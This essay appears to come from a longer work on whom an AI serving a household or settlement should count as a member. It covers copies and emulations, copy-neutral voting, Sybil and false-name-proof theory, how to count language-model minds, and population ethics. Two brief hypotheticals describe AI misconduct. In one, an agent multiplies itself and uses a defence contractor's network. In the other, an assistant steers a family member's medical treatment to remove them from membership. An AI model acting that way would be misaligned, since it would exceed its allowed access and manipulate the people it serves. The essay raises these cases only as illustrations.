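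Even beings with equal status may deserve different treatment. Bostrom and Shulman note that doctors might give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient who would benefit more, and that parents have special duties to their own children. They also accept that the law might give copies made by illegal mass replication less political power than similar minds created in other ways. This is consistent with their principle about origins, which covers moral status, not political rights.

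The same reasoning applies to authority over an AI. Moral status gives someone a claim on how others treat them, but it does not by itself give them authority over the household's assistant, which is a power over how it treats everyone in the house. The tenants in a block of flats can matter as much as the owners without having the right to instruct the manager. A company can instruct an AI even though few people think a company has moral status of its own. The emulation should at least be a beneficiary if it is conscious and the two principles are right.

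Supporters need a further argument to show that the emulation should also be a member. They could argue that it is the same person as the man who had a say before, or that nobody else can be trusted to protect it. Moret's comparison with an AI that follows only men shows that the second argument is serious. But that argument could also justify giving the emulation a guardian with a duty to object on its behalf, which is roughly how courts protect children.

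### One edit at a time

People would still count a woman with a cochlear implant as human, and her son too if a doctor had corrected one of his genes. One more implant or edit wouldn't change that. But enough of these changes could produce someone who shares very little with present humans.

Embryo editing has barely begun, and a child as heavily edited as the household's second daughter is still hypothetical. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable a single gene and protect them from HIV. In May 2025 three organisations of gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on creating children this way.

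Parfit imagined a series of cases in which scientists replace more and more of his cells with cells modelled on those of the film star Greta Garbo at the age of 30. After a few replacements, he has some of her memories and starts to enjoy acting. In the last case, the scientists destroy his body and make a replica of Garbo. He clearly survives the first few replacements but not the last case, and it is hard to believe that a few cells somewhere in between make the difference. No experiment could identify those cells, because the people in the middle cases could only report who they thought they were. Parfit concluded that anyone may draw a line, but that it will be arbitrary and can't justify treating one case as survival and the next as death.

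An arbitrary line can still be useful. A girl is as fit to vote the day before her eighteenth birthday as on the day itself, but the voting age works partly because nobody can move her birthday. A limit on the number of edits, or on how much of a brain may be artificial, would be easier to abuse. An assistant that arranged the family's medical care could steer a troublesome member's treatment just past the limit, so that they no longer counted as a member.

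A rule of descent would avoid drawing the line, since anyone with a member for a parent would also be a member. The rule would include the edited daughter, but also all her descendants, however much they were changed. Each generation might approve of the changes it makes to the next, even though the first would have been horrified by the last. This doesn't worry some writers. Sauchelli quotes Toby Ord, who would count any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to as part of humanity, and Hilary Greaves, who doesn't think it would be a concern in itself if our successors evolved into another species. Their attitude seems reasonable for slow, undirected evolution. It is harder to accept if an AI chooses the edits, or if, as Baum suggested, the descendants might never exist unless an AI first gives them standing.

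Requiring members to be biological also causes problems. Sauchelli imagines that the environment deteriorates so badly that people must gradually replace everything except their brains or nervous systems with machinery. They keep their memories and plans, and may later return to living bodies. If humanity includes only biological organisms descended from *Homo sapiens*, humanity would die out once these operations succeeded. An AI that used this definition to decide whom to serve would then stop taking instructions from the people it had helped save.

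## How much should copies count?

Suppose a hundred people, all undisputed members of the group, share an AI that does what the majority wants. They are deciding whether it should build a dam, with 60 for it and 40 against. One of the opponents, who lives as an emulation, starts 30 copies of herself overnight. If every running instance has a vote, 21 copies would be enough to defeat the dam, and with 30 the count the next morning is 60 for and 70 against, although nobody has changed their mind.

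The dam's supporters could make copies too, and then the side with more computers would win. Shulman and Bostrom (*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, 2020) point out that digital minds could multiply exponentially as long as their work paid for the hardware. Population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. Bostrom and Shulman later concluded that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either modify the principle of "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds.

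Such restrictions could look like prejudice against software, so Shulman and Bostrom ask whether people would accept them for themselves. If anyone could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit how many babies people made. And if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones".

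Baum, by contrast, thinks it would arguably be unjust to disenfranchise AI copies because they could outvote humans. He compares this to apartheid South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to the black majority. The comparison seems weak for 30 copies that one voter started last night to win a vote, especially if the rule against them applies to anyone who copies themselves. It is much stronger for copies that have had jobs and families of their own for decades. They did not choose how they came into existence, and the vote they were created to win is long over.

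### Four ways to count copies

A voting rule is copy-neutral if making copies never raises a lineage's total weight. If W(n) is the total weight of a lineage with n running members, then W(n + 1) must not exceed W(n), as long as nothing else changes. The dam opponent's lineage started with one vote, so it must still have at most one when it has 31 members. The test covers only voting weight, so the 30 extra members can still campaign.

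One vote per instance clearly fails, because n copies of a person get n votes (W(n) = n). It is also easy to exploit at short notice, since a voter can start her copies on the morning of a vote and delete them that evening. The rule's great merit is that it gives copies who have lived apart for twenty years a full vote each, like any other adults.

If each lineage has one vote, people can't gain votes by copying themselves. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a version of this rule in which people who duplicate themselves must share their voting power with their copies. The dam opponent and her 30 copies would each have about 0.03 votes, and the dam would still win by 60 to 40. In the household, the daughter and her ten thousand copies would share one vote. With one vote per instance, they would have 10,001 votes to three for her parents and brother.

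If all members of a lineage always share its vote equally, one copy can take over the vote by making another thousand copies of herself. It would be safer if each member could divide only her own share. But if she has to give each new copy half of her remaining share, someone who starts with a full vote and makes 30 copies one after another ends up with about a billionth of a vote, while her first copy has half. Letting her choose the split would avoid this.

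Lineage voting also gives people a reason to copy their opponents. Suppose someone steals a supporter's backup, starts nine copies and alters them to oppose the dam. If the supporter and the nine copies have equal shares, nine-tenths of the supporter's vote has changed sides. Doing this to twelve supporters would defeat the dam by 50.8 votes to 49.2. The rule is still copy-neutral, because no lineage has gained weight, but the altered copies now control part of the supporters' vote. The group could give a copy a share only if the person it came from agreed. But a cheat could still edit a copy until nobody recognised it, or build a new mind with the same opinions, and register either as a separate lineage. Copy-neutrality doesn't cover minds that really are new, so the group would need another rule for those.

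Lineage voting looks harsh once the copies have lived apart for twenty years. One of the opponent's copies might be a nurse in another country, and another might have changed her mind about dams and started building them. Each copy's vote would still count for a thirty-first of her neighbour's.

Similarity weighting is meant to fix this by giving less weight to minds that resemble each other, whatever their ancestry. In a simple version, each pair of people gets a similarity score between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). A person's weight is 1 divided by the sum of her scores with everyone in the group, including her score of 1 with herself. If the 31 instances are identical to each other and have nothing in common with anyone else, each has a weight of 1/31 and the lineage has one vote. As the instances become less alike, their weights grow. When every pair of instances has a score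 of 0.5, each instance has a weight of 1/16 and the lineage has about 1.9 votes.

The gradual increase is attractive, but it means that the rule isn't copy-neutral once copies differ at all. A voter could gain votes by giving each copy a different favourite colour, taste in music and set of childhood memories, without changing its opinion of dams. A lineage whose members all have a score of s with each other can never have more than 1/s votes, however many copies it makes, so at a score of 0.5 the limit is two. The opponents could still win if 22 of them made 30 such copies each.

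A bigger drawback is that the rule penalises people who have never copied themselves. Suppose the dam's 60 supporters come from one close-knit town and have a score of just 0.02 with each other, while the 40 opponents have nothing in common with anyone. Each supporter's weight falls to about 0.46, so the supporters have 27.5 votes and lose to the opponents' 40. Someone could also weaken a rival group by making minds that resemble its members, without stealing any backups.

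The last approach eventually gives copies full votes, but limits how many copies a person may make or makes new copies wait before they can vote. An 18-year wait would treat them like children. The wait would not make the rule copy-neutral, since 30 copies made today would add 30 votes in 18 years, but few people would plan that far ahead to win a vote about a dam.

The effect of the 18-year wait depends heavily on whether the group counts the time a copy experiences or the time on the calendar. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human brains. At a thousand times human speed, a copy would experience 18 years in less than a week. If the group used the calendar, the same copy would wait for what felt like 18,000 years. Its maker could also keep it switched off until the wait was nearly over, so that it had no time to develop opinions of its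 own. The group could require both 18 calendar years and a certain amount of separate experience, in which case most copies would have a full vote after twenty years apart.

No rule can be strictly copy-neutral and also give every long-separated copy a full vote. If one person made 30 copies and each eventually got a vote, the lineage would go from one vote to 31. People accept that children eventually add to a family's votes, because raising them is a slow and unreliable way to win elections. A group that wanted to be fair to old copies would have to make copying a similarly slow and unreliable way to gain votes.

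### What the theorems about false identities prove

Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem, in which one participant pretends to be many. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur considered a large network whose members know each other only through messages. He proved that unless a central authority vouches for identities, a participant can always present more than one identity, except under conditions that no large network could meet in practice.

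His proofs cover the ways a network might check newcomers. It could give every identity a hard computing puzzle, but a machine with ten times the resources of the weakest permitted member can then pass as ten members. If the network doesn't test everyone at once, a single machine can take the tests one after another and collect any number of identities. Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs ten existing members to vouch for it, and 1,000 honest members check newcomers at different times, even the weakest cheat can present a different identity to each group of ten and get a hundred accepted.

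The dam opponent's copies would pass all these tests honestly, because they are 31 separate minds. Douceur's result matters more for lineage voting, because if strangers on a network can't prove that they are separate machines, they can't prove that they have separate ancestors either. Someone whom everyone else trusts would have to keep a register of who copied whom.

A voting rule might make the register unnecessary if it were false-name-proof, meaning that nobody ever benefits from voting under more than one identity. Majority voting isn't false-name-proof, as the dam vote shows. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) explain in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that for a choice between two options, the best false-name-proof rule is to pick an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise toss a coin. Under this rule, if 100 people vote for the dam and one votes against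 it, the dam has a 50 percent chance of being approved.

If extra ballots are free, a second ballot for the dam must not improve its chances, or a supporter would cast two. The same is true of a third ballot or a hundredth. So once each side has at least one ballot, more ballots can't change the result. A vote of 100 to 1 must be settled the same way as a vote of 1 to 1, and a rule that treats both options alike has to settle that by tossing a coin.

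The theorem applies when officials see only a pile of ballots, whereas lineage voting relies on knowing which ballots come from the same lineage. It therefore doesn't prove that people and copies can't vote together fairly. The theorem also assumes that extra votes are free. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) works out the best rule when each extra vote costs something. If that cost is a fraction c of what winning is worth to the voter, and both sides have some support, the rule chooses the leading option with probability 1/2 + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1.

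Suppose each copy costs the dam opponent 1 percent of what winning is worth to her. With a lead of 20, the dam has a 70 percent chance of winning. Her 30 copies would raise her side's chance from 30 to 60 percent, but they would cost her as much as that improvement is worth, so she has no reason to make them. If each copy cost 2.5 percent instead, the same lead would make the dam certain to win if nobody cheats. Wagman and Conitzer proved that as the number of voters grows, the chance that this rule picks the majority's choice approaches 100 percent, because very close votes become rarer.

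The rule works only if voters pay for their own copies. If all 40 opponents split the cost of the 30 copies, each would pay less than 1 percent of what winning is worth, and their chance of winning would rise by 30 percentage points. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that can withstand such deals. If each copy cost 1 percent of what winning is worth, that rule would give the dam a 50.4 percent chance, hardly better than a coin toss. Copies that earn wages would make the problem worse, since they might cost their maker nothing. A fee for copying would therefore have to be added to the running costs and be high enough to deter a whole faction.

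Some decisions don't require counting. In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) looked for rules under which nobody gains by voting twice or by staying at home. If people may rank the options in any order, such rules cannot treat all the options alike. One such rule keeps things as they are unless everyone votes for a change. A single objection is enough to block a change, so ten thousand copies can't block anything that the daughter couldn't block alone. Better results are possible when people choose a set of things and their opinion of each one doesn't depend on the others. For example, if a family's assistant adds an item to the shopping list whenever anyone asks for it, nobody gains by asking twice. A dispute over a dam doesn't have this structure, and most disputes worth copying yourself for are probably more like the dam.

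Where counting is necessary, officials may not have to investigate everyone. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (Conitzer, 2007), officials check whether selected groups of ballots came from different voters and discard some if they did not. In the dam vote, they could ask the opponents, who cast 70 ballots, to show that 61 came from different lineages, but the opponents could show only 40.

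### Can proof of personhood help?

Proof-of-personhood schemes are meant to give every human being exactly one credential, which websites or voting systems can check. CAPTCHAs, an older method, are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for computers. Conitzer and Yokoo point out that these puzzles could stop a program from opening thousands of accounts but not a person from opening several by hand. Researchers also tried to design a memory test that a person could pass only once, but it did not work reliably enough to use.

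The main alternative is to check people's bodies. The project World, formerly Worldcoin, photographs people's irises and gives each person one credential. India's national identity system, Aadhaar, uses fingerprints and irises to stop people from enrolling twice. Both rely on an organisation that decides who has enrolled, the kind of central authority Douceur thought necessary. Neither system can prevent people from lending or selling their credentials, or letting an AI use them.

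These schemes would exclude uploads almost by accident. The grandfather's emulation couldn't pass an eye scan because it has no eyes. If the daughter enrolled before she became an emulation, her ten thousand copies might all remember her password, but the system would accept only one vote from them. This would be a crude form of lineage voting, with the first copy to log in casting the vote for all of them. If she never enrolled, they would have no vote. The companion AI couldn't enrol, however strong its claim to be one of the family. Proof of personhood is therefore useful to a group that has already decided to count living human bodies, but it doesn't help a group decide whether to count that way.

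### How many members is an AI model?

An emulation clearly began as one person, but a language model has no such starting point. Suppose a company uses one set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to hold a million conversations at once on ten thousand chips. If the model had standing, it might have one vote for the set of weights, ten thousand for the chips, or a million for the conversations.

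*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares candidates for what would count as a single mind, if language models have minds at all. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model itself, partly because it is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation, and partly because it behaves very differently from one conversation to the next. Chips are also poor candidates, because a company may process one step of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and each chip handles many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously the "virtual instance", the model as it runs in a single conversation, wherever the chips are. Chalmers prefers the "thread", which continues even if the company switches to a different model halfway through the conversation.

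Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks that even a conversation is too loosely connected to be one mind. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens and runs its calculations separately for each one. Birch argues that little connects these runs except the transcript and their similar weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores intermediate results from earlier tokens and uses them later. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than today's leading ones, these stored results give the calculation for the 101st token 64,000 links to earlier tokens.

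They also tested whether these stored results affect how a model describes itself. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious, and altered some of the stored results from its earlier replies without changing the transcript. Then they asked it ten times who it was. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original results, and a language model every time with the altered ones. This is good evidence that the stored results matter, but it is less clear that they answer Birch, because a computer can normally recalculate all of them from the transcript and the weights.

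Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas, the fairly stable characters that a model can adopt. Suppose that in 10,000 of the million conversations, the model starts as a helpful assistant and turns into the character that claims to be conscious. If each stretch of one persona in one conversation is a mind, there are 1,010,000 minds. If a mind is whatever produces a given persona across all conversations, there are two. Beckmann and Butlin do not choose among these two candidates and the virtual instance.

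Most of these answers would work badly as voting rules. With one vote per conversation, anyone could create a voter by opening a new chat window, which is even easier than copying an emulation. With one vote per persona in each conversation, a user could change who was voting by talking the model into a different character. With one vote per set of weights, a company could get a hundred votes by slightly retraining its model a hundred times. A group that gave the companion AI a say would do better to treat all its conversations and retrained versions as one lineage, regardless of which ones turned out to be minds.

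Courts will face a similar question sooner, because they need to know which AI to hold responsible for harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone asking an AI agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the AIs has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody can say how many there were.

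Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AIs run and identifiable humans own. It could hold property and be sued, and it would act only through a secure digital certificate. The AIs in charge would want to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since any others might waste the money and computing power they needed. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect each A-corp to come to behave like a single agent, however many copies work for it. This may be a sensible way to decide who pays damages, but giving each A-corp a vote would fail because one owner could set up a hundred of them. A group could avoid that problem by counting owners instead.

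### Counting experiences and counting votes

Lineage voting doesn't imply that 31 copies matter no more than one person. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once, other things being equal. If they are right, torturing the dam opponent and her 30 copies would be about 31 times as bad as torturing her alone, even if all 31 felt exactly the same thing. They also hold that the amount of experience depends on how much time passes for the mind. On this view, a copy running ten times as fast has as much experience in a day as ten copies at normal speed, but hardly anyone would give it ten votes.

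Votes are also meant to pool what people know, but 31 minds that had the same memories until last night together know little more than one of them does. Another purpose is to share power among people who disagree, which can't be done fairly if some people can gain power by copying themselves. Votes also protect people from neglect. Copies have a stronger claim to votes on this ground because each can suffer separately, though basic rights or a guardian could give them much of the same protection.

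The philosopher Jeff Sebo makes a related distinction in *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He thinks basic rights come from having interests, so people keep them wherever they travel, while political rights, such as the right to take part in a country's decisions, depend on belonging to a particular community. He asks whether AIs that have interests, live in a community and have a stake in it should have some political rights too. The same question applies to copies that have lived somewhere for twenty years.

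Separating votes from welfare still leaves some reasons to make copies. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income that goes equally to humans and digital minds. If digital minds multiplied quickly, the payments would have to shrink until each one could keep a digital mind running but not feed a human. In the household, the daughter's copies could share a single vote and still need most of the family's money for computing power. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if reproduction were very easy, would-be parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs. Under that rule, the daughter could start ten thousand copies only after setting aside enough money to keep them all running.

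## Should people who do not exist yet count?

Lineage voting can give copies a share of the original person's vote, but a new mind has no ancestor whose vote it could share. The companion AI could not be consulted before the assistant built it, yet within a few months it had opinions about the household. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether the interests of such beings matter before they exist, mostly with children and environmental policy in mind.

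Much depends on whether the newcomer will exist anyway. If the mother was already pregnant when the family got its assistant, her son was going to be born whatever the assistant did, whereas the companion exists only because the assistant built it. Tännsjö calls someone like the son a necessary person relative to a decision, because he will exist whichever way it goes. A merely possible person is someone who would have existed only if the decision had gone differently. Whether someone is a necessary person can change from one decision to the next. The companion was not one when the assistant was deciding whether to build it, but it is one when the assistant decides how warm to keep the house next week. Under CEV, neither the son nor the companion has a say at the start.

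### Four views and one choice

Greaves's *Population axiology* surveys theories for ranking outcomes in which different people exist. Presentism counts only people who exist now. Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whichever option the chooser takes. Actualism counts everyone who ever actually exists, including future people, but nobody who merely might have existed. The total view ranks outcomes by the total well-being of everyone in them. The first three are attempts to capture the view of the philosopher Jan Narveson, who was in favour of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people". Philosophers devised all four theories to judge outcomes, so they apply most directly to beneficiaries. If used as membership rules, they would determine whose wishes an AI adds up.

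Suppose an AI serves a settlement of ten people and has enough spare computing power to start 20 new digital minds. It can create nobody, create group A or create group B. Each of the ten values these options at 5, 4 and 3 respectively, because newcomers would use some of the settlement's resources and group B would use more. Each member of either group would value a world containing their own group at 10. Never existing scores 0.

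Presentism and necessitarianism count only the ten, since nobody else exists now or would exist under all three options. Creating nobody scores 50, creating A scores 40 and creating B scores 30, so the AI should create nobody. The total view also counts the newcomers, who add 200 points to any world that contains them. Creating A then scores 240 and creating B scores 230, so the AI should create A.

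Actualism has no answer until we know what the AI will do, because that determines whom to count.

| What the AI does | Whom actualism counts | Nobody | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates nobody | The ten | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Creates A | The ten and A | 50 | 240 | 30 |
| Creates B | The ten and B | 50 | 40 | 230 |

In every row, the option the AI has taken has the highest total. This is true even of creating B, which the ten like least and which the total view ranks below A. So whichever option the AI takes, it will have chosen correctly by the standards of the people who then exist.

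Presentism and necessitarianism agree here, but they can disagree in other cases. Suppose another company will start ten minds next month from finished designs, whatever the AI does, and each of them would value the three options at 3, 6 and 2. Presentism ignores these minds and still favours creating nobody, while necessitarianism counts them and favours A, by 100 to 80.

### What is wrong with each view

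Greaves finds few, if any, serious defenders of presentism. If an AI must choose between two future populations, one blissful and one in agony, and nobody alive today cares which, presentism ranks the two as equally good. Necessitarianism does the same if the populations contain different people. Many philosophers drawn to such views therefore make them asymmetric. Thornley explains in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that an asymmetric view gives full weight to the bad lives of extra people but not to their good ones. This changes nothing in the settlement, because all the newcomers would have good lives.

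Another defect of necessitarianism is that whether a person's interests count can depend on what other options the AI has. Suppose an AI is certain to create a particular person, and can give her either a poor life or, by making existing people slightly worse off, a good one. Her interests count because she will exist either way. If the AI could also choose not to create her, she would no longer be a necessary person, and her interests would not count in the choice between the good life and the poor one, even if the AI never seriously considered the new option. An AI that can always decline to create someone would therefore hardly ever have to consider a new person's interests before creating them.

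Actualism is more popular, and its verdict on the settlement has a respectable defence. In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, Spencer argues that some options are attractively permissible, meaning that they are permissible if chosen but not if some other option is chosen. A couple who decide against having a child who would have been happy do nothing wrong. If they do have the child, they can be glad they did, and Spencer thinks that having her was then the only right choice. He rejects the reverse case, in which an option is permissible only as long as nobody takes it. Standard actualism allows this, because it permits creating a miserable person as long as one doesn't do it. Spencer's repaired version, stable actualism, rules this out. It seems not to change the result for the settlement, since none of the three options there is wrong if chosen. That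 may be acceptable for a couple, who are entitled to make up their own minds about children, but it is much less acceptable for an AI that is supposed to take direction from someone else.

*The Need for Merely Possible People* (Gustafsson, 2024) describes another problem for actualism, which arises when choices come in sequence. In its example, Alice will have a well-being of 3 if Bob never exists. If the chooser creates Bob, they must then choose between giving Alice 2 and Bob 5 and giving Alice 4 and Bob 1. Both people exist by then, so an actualist who adds up well-being will prefer the first option, by 7 to 5. An actualist who foresees this, and who is not in fact going to create Bob, counts only Alice and leaves her at 3, since creating Bob would leave her with 2. Following actualism therefore leads to a worse result for Alice, the only person it counts, than creating Bob and then choosing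 the option that gives her 4.

The total view avoids these problems but leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living. Suppose the AI could reduce the ten to a well-being of 0.1 each and create 3,000 people who also have 0.1 each. The total would be 301, which is more than the 240 from creating A. Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving extra weight to existing people without letting them override everyone else. In the settlement, creating nobody would be better than creating A only if the ten counted more than twenty times as much as the newcomers.

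Greaves also describes a series of proofs that no theory of this kind can satisfy certain sets of conditions, even though each condition looks compelling. Designers who use one of these theories therefore have to decide which unwelcome consequence to accept.

The three views that treat some people as extra also depend on how the puzzles about identity are resolved. When the assistant starts a second emulation of the grandfather, it creates nobody new if the emulation is the grandfather, but an extra person if the emulation is someone else. Thornley has some sympathy for the argument that if questions about identity are empty, as Parfit thought, moral obligations cannot depend on them. It would be odd if the emulation's interests mattered today only if one theory of personal identity were true.

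### Does never existing have a score?

The settlement's totals assume that never existing is worth 0 for the person who never exists. *The Value of Existence* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) explains that philosophers disagree about whether this makes sense. Melinda Roberts accepts the assumption, arguing that someone who doesn't exist has no properties, and an empty set of properties adds up to no well-being. The economist Partha Dasgupta had earlier argued that the unborn are not a class of people, so it is meaningless to assign them any level of well-being, even zero. John Broome argued that it can never be better for a person to live than never to have lived. If it were, never living would have been worse for her, but if she had never lived, there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for.

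Arrhenius and Rabinowicz take a middle position. They think Broome's conclusion doesn't follow, because a comparison involving a person requires only that she exist when it holds. A living woman can truly say that her life is better for her than never existing, even though nothing would have been worse for her if she had never lived. To judge what is better for her, they imagine a guardian angel who cares only about her. The angel would prefer a good life for her to no life, and no life to a wretched one, without assigning her a level of well-being in a world where she doesn't exist.

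The total view avoids these problems because it adds up the well-being of the people in each world, and people who don't exist in a world add nothing to its total. It needs a zero point for well-being, usually the level at which a life becomes worth living. Some philosophers choose a higher level, called a critical level, and subtract it from each person's well-being before adding. Creating A would still be better than creating nobody as long as the critical level was below 9.5.

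Actualism is more sensitive, because the chooser's freedom depends on whether people can compare existing with never existing. The exact score given to never existing hardly matters, since each option still wins once the AI has taken it at any score below 9, such as 3 or 8. The same is true if the angels can only rank the options and the AI counts how many people prefer each one instead of adding up points. Once B exists, for example, 20 people prefer B to creating nobody and ten prefer the reverse. But if Broome is right that existing can't be compared with never existing, the newcomers have no view about whether creating them was better than creating nobody. Only the ten have a view, and they prefer creating nobody, so actualism then agrees with presentism.

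### Why approval from the created proves little

If an AI that had created group B asked its members whether it had done the right thing, all 20 would say yes. Relying on their answer runs into the non-identity problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces to how easily any of us might never have existed. A different egg or sperm would have produced a different child, and a split-second delay is probably enough to change which sperm arrives first. An assistant that manages a couple's calendar may therefore affect which child they have by rescheduling a dinner.

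In Parfit's main example, a community uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse. If the community had conserved its resources, different people would have been born, and those who live through the bad times would never have existed. So if their lives are still worth living, depletion has not made any of them worse off. Yet the fall in the quality of life is surely a reason against depletion.

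Thornley reduces the problem to a choice between creating one person, Healthy, with a well-being of 100, and a different person, Unhealthy, with a well-being of 1. Unhealthy would be glad to exist and could not complain that she should have been healthier, because the alternative was to create someone else. Some person-affecting views, which Thornley calls wide, treat the two as counterparts, as if one person could have had either life, and so require the chooser to create Healthy. Other views, including the total view, accept that a choice can be wrong without being bad for anyone. Still others hold that creating someone can wrong her even if it leaves her no worse off.

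On any of these views, approval from the people an AI creates is weak evidence that it was right to create them. Group B would approve of its creation, but group A would have approved just as firmly if the AI had created it instead. Approval therefore can't show that the AI chose the better group, or that it should have created anyone. At most, it shows that the people created think their lives are worth having. Disapproval would be far more informative, because people with good lives rarely wish they had never existed.

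Even the modest reading of a newcomer's "yes" assumes that nobody designed the newcomer to say it. Bostrom and Shulman want AIs to be likely to approve of having been created, but would avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable, even if it approved. In their earlier paper, they ask whether it is objectionable to engineer a new mind's preferences to secure its consent, and suggest comparing this with shaping human children's preferences in a similar way.

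### Future generations and posthumans

Baum argues that an AI that gave standing only to people alive today might let them use up resources and pollute the planet, leaving later generations to live with the damage. He calls this "an extreme intergenerational injustice". Those generations could vastly outnumber the present one, since the Earth may remain habitable for a few billion years. He thinks children are at less risk because their parents have standing and care about them.

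Baum's own evidence makes present people's concern for the distant future a shaky safeguard for later generations, even if people would care more after thinking carefully. He cites a review of 41 studies that measured how much people discount future gains and losses. The annual rates ran from minus 6 percent, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it doesn't matter at all. Some of that spread came from the studies' subject matter, but much of it apparently came from their methods. An AI that protected later generations only through the wishes of living people could therefore protect them well or not at all, depending on how its designers chose to measure those wishes.

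The word "injustice" is harder to defend, because the non-identity problem makes it unclear who the victims are. *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025) argues that we can have duties to people who don't exist yet, because they will have rights once they are born and we must not encroach on those rights now. It treats the non-identity problem as a more serious worry than the fact that these people don't exist yet, but not an intractable one. Baum's conclusion probably doesn't depend on there being victims, because on the total view a ruined planet would be a terrible outcome even if everyone on it would never have existed without the ruin.

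Baum also argues that an AI that ran the world according to humanity's CEV might never create posthumans, since people might prefer to stay human. He cites a poll in which most Americans opposed a range of enhancement technologies. If the designers had also given posthumans standing, however, the AI could balance the posthumans' desire to exist against the humans' desire to stay as they are, and might create them. Baum finds it somewhat ironic that some supporters of CEV hope for a posthuman future but would give standing only to humanity.

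The balancing he describes requires the AI to consider the desires of beings who will never exist if the humans win. Under presentism and necessitarianism, those desires would not count. Under actualism, either result would be justified, provided that the posthumans cared enough about existing. Only under the total view would what posthumans stand to gain count whether or not the AI creates them. Even then, someone would have to specify which posthumans to consider. Some might live for a thousand years, and others might share a single memory. Each kind would want to exist, but many could not share a planet. An AI can't consult them all, so whoever chose the candidates would have a great deal of control over the result.

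### Can anyone speak for them?

Tännsjö answers an objection to the all-affected principle, which says that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The objection is that our political decisions affect future people, who can't take part in making them, so the principle must be wrong or at least utopian. Tännsjö replies that we don't affect future people. He argues that after a few generations almost everyone who exists will owe their existence to what we did, and that not creating someone affects nobody.

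Tännsjö's critics have argued that future people, whoever they turn out to be, will share an interest in our disposing of nuclear waste safely. Tännsjö replies that a future person will not have that interest if safer disposal would have prevented her from existing. Careless disposal may still be wrong, but not because it harms those people.

His argument is weaker for digital minds. He concedes that he could harm a distant stranger by hiding a can of poisoned food for her to find, because the can does not affect who she is. A mind that an AI starts from a stored file is in much the same position. The company that holds the grandfather's scan can run it next year in pleasant or dreadful surroundings, and the same emulation wakes up either way. Once someone has firmly decided to run the file, the choice of surroundings affects a particular individual who is not yet there to take part.

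A common proposal is to appoint proxies for future people. Several philosophers have suggested reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future generations, and Lawrence and Reder (2025) draw on the all-affected principle to support proxy representation internationally. Baum expects that an AI which gave future people standing would need something similar, since it couldn't survey them or observe their behaviour. Designers would have to choose the proxies and decide how to learn their views.

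*Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning* (2022) proposes choosing representatives whom we could reasonably expect future generations to accept. The best candidates have experiences similar to those of future generations and are motivated to act for them. The paper concludes that communities already suffering from climate change fit best. This is sensible for climate planning, because some people already live in conditions that others will face later. But it is hard to think of anyone whose experiences are similar to those of a kind of mind that nobody has built.

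Campos (2020), in *Representing the Future*, doubts that proxies represent future people. Representatives normally get their authority from the people they represent and answer to them, but the unborn cannot appoint or dismiss anyone. Nobody knows how many future people there will be, and if each had equal weight, an open-ended future would give them a permanent supermajority over the living. Campos also rejects young voters as stand-ins, citing evidence that young adults take more risks than older ones and tend to focus on what is urgent.

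Tännsjö's objection applies even to an honest proxy. He compares a policy that leads to ten billion very happy people with one that leads to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If the proxies speak for whoever will exist, they will report that their clients are pleased with either policy. If they speak for everyone who might exist, with one vote each, the eleven billion outvote the ten billion. Weighting the votes by how much each possible person has at stake reverses that result, but it makes the procedure equivalent to the total view, which implies the repugnant conclusion. In the settlement, proxies for both groups would make the AI create A, and the ten people who live there could not stop them.

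Tännsjö is a total utilitarian and doesn't mind the conclusion, but he thinks tallying interests that nobody holds yet is a fanciful way to run a democracy. He would have the present generation try to work out what is morally right for the future. An AI that follows a group would then ask the members what they think is right as well as what they want for themselves. The decision would stay with people who already exist, some of whom may be wrong.

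These objections apply mostly to giving proxies a vote on who should exist. A proxy for people who will exist anyway has real clients, even if they can't give instructions yet. The ten minds that another company is about to start could have an advocate in the settlement this month and say next month whether she did a good job.

Campos suggests relying on children, who are alive now but will share much of their lives with people not yet born. A government that properly represents children's long-term interests, without giving them the vote, will also protect some of the interests of those who come later. In the household, the son may share sixty years with relatives who have not been conceived yet, so an assistant that kept the house sound and the savings intact for him would be doing much of what a proxy for those relatives would ask. But the son's interests would be a poor guide to what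 the companion AI would want.

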